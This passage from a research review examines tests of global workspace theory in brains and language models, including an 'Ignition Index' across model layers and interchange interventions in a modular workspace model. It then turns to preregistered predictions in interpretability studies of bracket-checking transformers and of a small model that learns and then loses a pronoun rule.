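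The successful predictions are less informative than the failed ones. Every picture was clearly visible, so activity that accompanied the pictures might reflect visual processing that also happens unconsciously. But a mechanism that is necessary for consciousness should still have appeared whenever someone saw a picture. The consortium planned a second experiment in which distraction keeps people from seeing some of the pictures, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice.

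Registering the predictions also did not settle how to combine them. The consortium usually did not count a theory as having failed if its prediction held for at least one of the features tested, and Ferrante and colleagues call for a quantitative way to weigh the evidence. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes another collaboration's plan to do this with a Bayesian comparison of its theories' registered predictions.

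### An ignition index for language models

If the core of workspace theory is a kind of computation, researchers can look for it in an artificial network. Rahbar's *The Ignition Index* (August 2026) embellishes the theory to predict that information should become readable abruptly as it passes through a model's layers. Rahbar trained a probe at every layer to judge, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy at layer ℓ:

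accuracy(ℓ) = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The index is β, the steepness of the curve around its midpoint ℓ₀. Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking some of the words, and tested 12 models. Nine were ordinary transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families. The other three were Huginn, a transformer that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and two Mamba models, which have no attention. Rahbar fixed four hypotheses before collecting the data.

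| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Huginn has the steepest curve and Mamba the least steep | Huginn averaged 111, ordinary transformers 130 and Mamba 68.7 |
| Larger models in a family have steeper curves | Steepness fell from the second-largest to the largest model in every family |
| Clearer input makes the curve steeper | No consistent increase, and some models had the steepest curves with heavy masking |
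| Steepness jumps during training when the model learns to continue repeated sequences, around step 2,000 | It jumped at step 256 in one model and showed no clear jump in another |

Rahbar counts three of the four hypotheses as unconfirmed but regards the first as valid in a refined form. When Rahbar measured Huginn across repetitions of its block instead of across layers, the index rose to 234.8. It makes sense to look for ignition along the loop, but Rahbar chose this measurement because the registered one had failed, so ignition along the loop is a new prediction that needs testing on another model with loops. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that when models are compared with people, a strong fit under one linking assumption can disappear under another.

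As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels that the probes had to learn. The average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the steep curves depend on real information about the sentences. But the control doesn't rule out the more ordinary explanation that a single layer completes the calculation a probe needs, which would make accuracy jump at that layer without any broadcasting.

The fitted values of β are also less precise than they look. According to Rahbar, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range within 4.39/β layers, which is about 0.03 of a layer for β = 130, but the probes measured accuracy only at whole layers. Even if depth runs from 0 to 1, as in Rahbar's graphs, the climb takes only about one layer of a 30-layer model. The data may therefore be too coarse to show many differences in β, and 23% of the fits reached the upper limit of 300. The average for Mamba is puzzling because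 it is lower than the figure for either Mamba model (111.5 and 78.9). Attention may well make transitions more abrupt, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Ignition without loops

Rahbar takes the S-shaped curve from a 2007 brain study by Antoine Del Cul and colleagues, in which prefrontal activity rose steeply as the stimulus became stronger. The Ignition Index replaces stimulus strength with layer depth. A test closer to the brain study would vary the masking in small steps and check whether information in a single layer appears all at once.

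A more basic difference is that ignition in the brain depends on loops. Neurons in the workspace excite one another, so a signal that crosses the threshold grows and then sustains itself. A transformer runs each layer only once per token, and a later layer can't strengthen an earlier one. Information can still persist, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it. But this happens to weak and strong signals alike, so persistence in a transformer isn't evidence of ignition.

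Rahbar lists self-amplifying loops among the requirements for ignition and concedes that the index measures only a structural analogue. In a network without loops, ignition can only mean that information suddenly becomes available to many later components above some threshold. This is a meaningful hypothesis about a transformer, but weaker than the one about the brain, and calling both "ignition" makes evidence for the transformer hypothesis look like evidence for the brain hypothesis. A fuller test would need to use a model like Huginn or follow a language model over many tokens, since each token it writes becomes part of its next input.

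### Who uses the broadcast

Workspace theory also claims that other processes use the information they receive. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, November 2026) tests this claim in a language model with 6.9 million parameters, built so that its four modules can communicate only through a shared workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. The model has to combine the two to answer "Where is the football?"

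Removing the workspace lowered accuracy on such questions by 69 to 78 percentage points. This shows that the workspace matters, but not what role it plays. The first module might send the name of the person holding the football, and the second might then look up that person's location. If the first module also had access to the locations, it could instead send the finished answer, which the second would only need to pass on.

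He and Wu separate these possibilities with an interchange intervention. In the first story, Bill is in the hospital, and Jeff is in the room and has the football. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen and has the football. He and Wu insert the first module's message from the run on the second story into the run on the first.

| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | room |
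| Passes on the answer from the other story | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | hospital |

In four trained models, the answer was the "hospital" type in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the intervention. He and Wu then kept the inserted message but restored the second module's original memory queries, the vectors it uses to look up its records. The original output returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. The message therefore works by changing which record the module looks up.

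The controls make this much more convincing than a high score alone would. He and Wu first built small networks that either had to pass on answers or had to combine information, and the test classified all 4,096 cases correctly. They also trained two models with the same architecture on different data. One passed on the answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other combined information in all 512. An ordinary interchange intervention could not distinguish them, because both accounts predict the same answer. In a third design, a single module read all the records, and the models hardly used the workspace. Removing what the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct.

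He and Wu fixed the test questions, the intervention site and the measures before evaluating the main models. Four more models, trained under a plan fixed in advance, gave the same result.

However, passing the test does not show that a model has a global workspace, because models whose modules sent messages directly to one another also passed. A stricter version, in which three modules receive the same message, is closer to the theory, though neither version tests ignition. After the intervention in the stricter version, all three modules gave the answers that fitted their own records in 84% of cases, compared with 3% before.

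It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary language models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, He and Wu inserted the representation of a name that the model later had to look up in a table. The model then gave the predicted combined answer 71 times out of 128, up from 12. This shows that one part of an ordinary transformer can use information from another in the way they describe, but they already knew where to intervene. As a next step, they suggest applying the test to the workspace-like representations that Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in large language models in 2026.

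These experiments test whether a language model performs a particular computation, not whether it is conscious. To conclude that it is conscious, one must also assume that the computation is enough for consciousness. Someone who accepts workspace theory might grant that premise if the network also met the theory's other conditions. A supporter of integrated information theory would reject it, because on that theory consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical system that runs the software. The Cogitate results did not decide between the two theories. Rahbar warns that a high Ignition Index is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness.

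### Registered thresholds in interpretability

Registering predictions in advance is useful in interpretability even without a theory of consciousness to test. The project that registered 223 claims about attention heads and established 220 of them worked under favourable conditions, because the researchers could calculate how many trials each claim would need. Other studies from 2026 had more mixed results.

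McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of a small transformer that checks brackets. One limited how far the network's answers could differ from those of the correct algorithm, and the network exceeded that limit by a factor of 1.74. It met the other three, but McCann points out that it could not have failed them. The explanation was the trained network with its weights slightly rearranged and labelled, so the two were bound to match.

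One of those three could originally have failed. It required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing each component. McCann first predicted the effects from the network's gradients, and across five networks the correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then kept the threshold but switched to a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, so the threshold no longer tested anything.

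The thresholds became informative again when McCann used the explanation of one network to predict the effects in others trained separately. The correlations were only between 0.52 and 0.69. This failure led McCann to propose that the networks store similar information in rotated coordinates, so the mapping assumption for one doesn't apply to another. Tests on nine Pythia models supported the idea. After a rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed a second model's activations almost as well as one trained on the second model.

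Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, give a fuller record of successes and failures. They studied why a small language model learns a rule and then loses it in the same training run. After "Sue cried because", the model learned to prefer "she" to "he" and was right 94% of the time by step 925, but by step 3,500 it almost always preferred "he". Of their registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a measure or an intervention had not met conditions set in advance. They had also named results that would count strongly against seven groups of predictions, and two of those results occurred.

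Some of the 22 predictions were safer than others. One of the safer ones was that the model's average preference for "she" over "he" would turn negative just as the rule collapsed. The test of the rule also checks which of the two words the model prefers, so the two changes were likely to happen at about the same time. They came within 100 steps of each other in the two runs where the measure was valid. A riskier prediction was that adding enough examples of the rule to the training data would restore it. This prediction failed even when the examples were three times as frequent as in a collection of texts from which the model had learned and kept the rule.

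Li and Sreedhar had also used how often the training text supports each rule to predict which rules would survive. Both registered rankings failed. When they checked the program that counted the supporting examples, they found that it had missed every girl's name in the web text, so the predictions were never properly tested. Registration had kept the researchers from changing the count after seeing the results, but it had also locked in the error.

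A simpler count fits the results, but the researchers found it only after seeing them. To test such candidates, they have trained more runs from new random starting points, which they have not yet examined.
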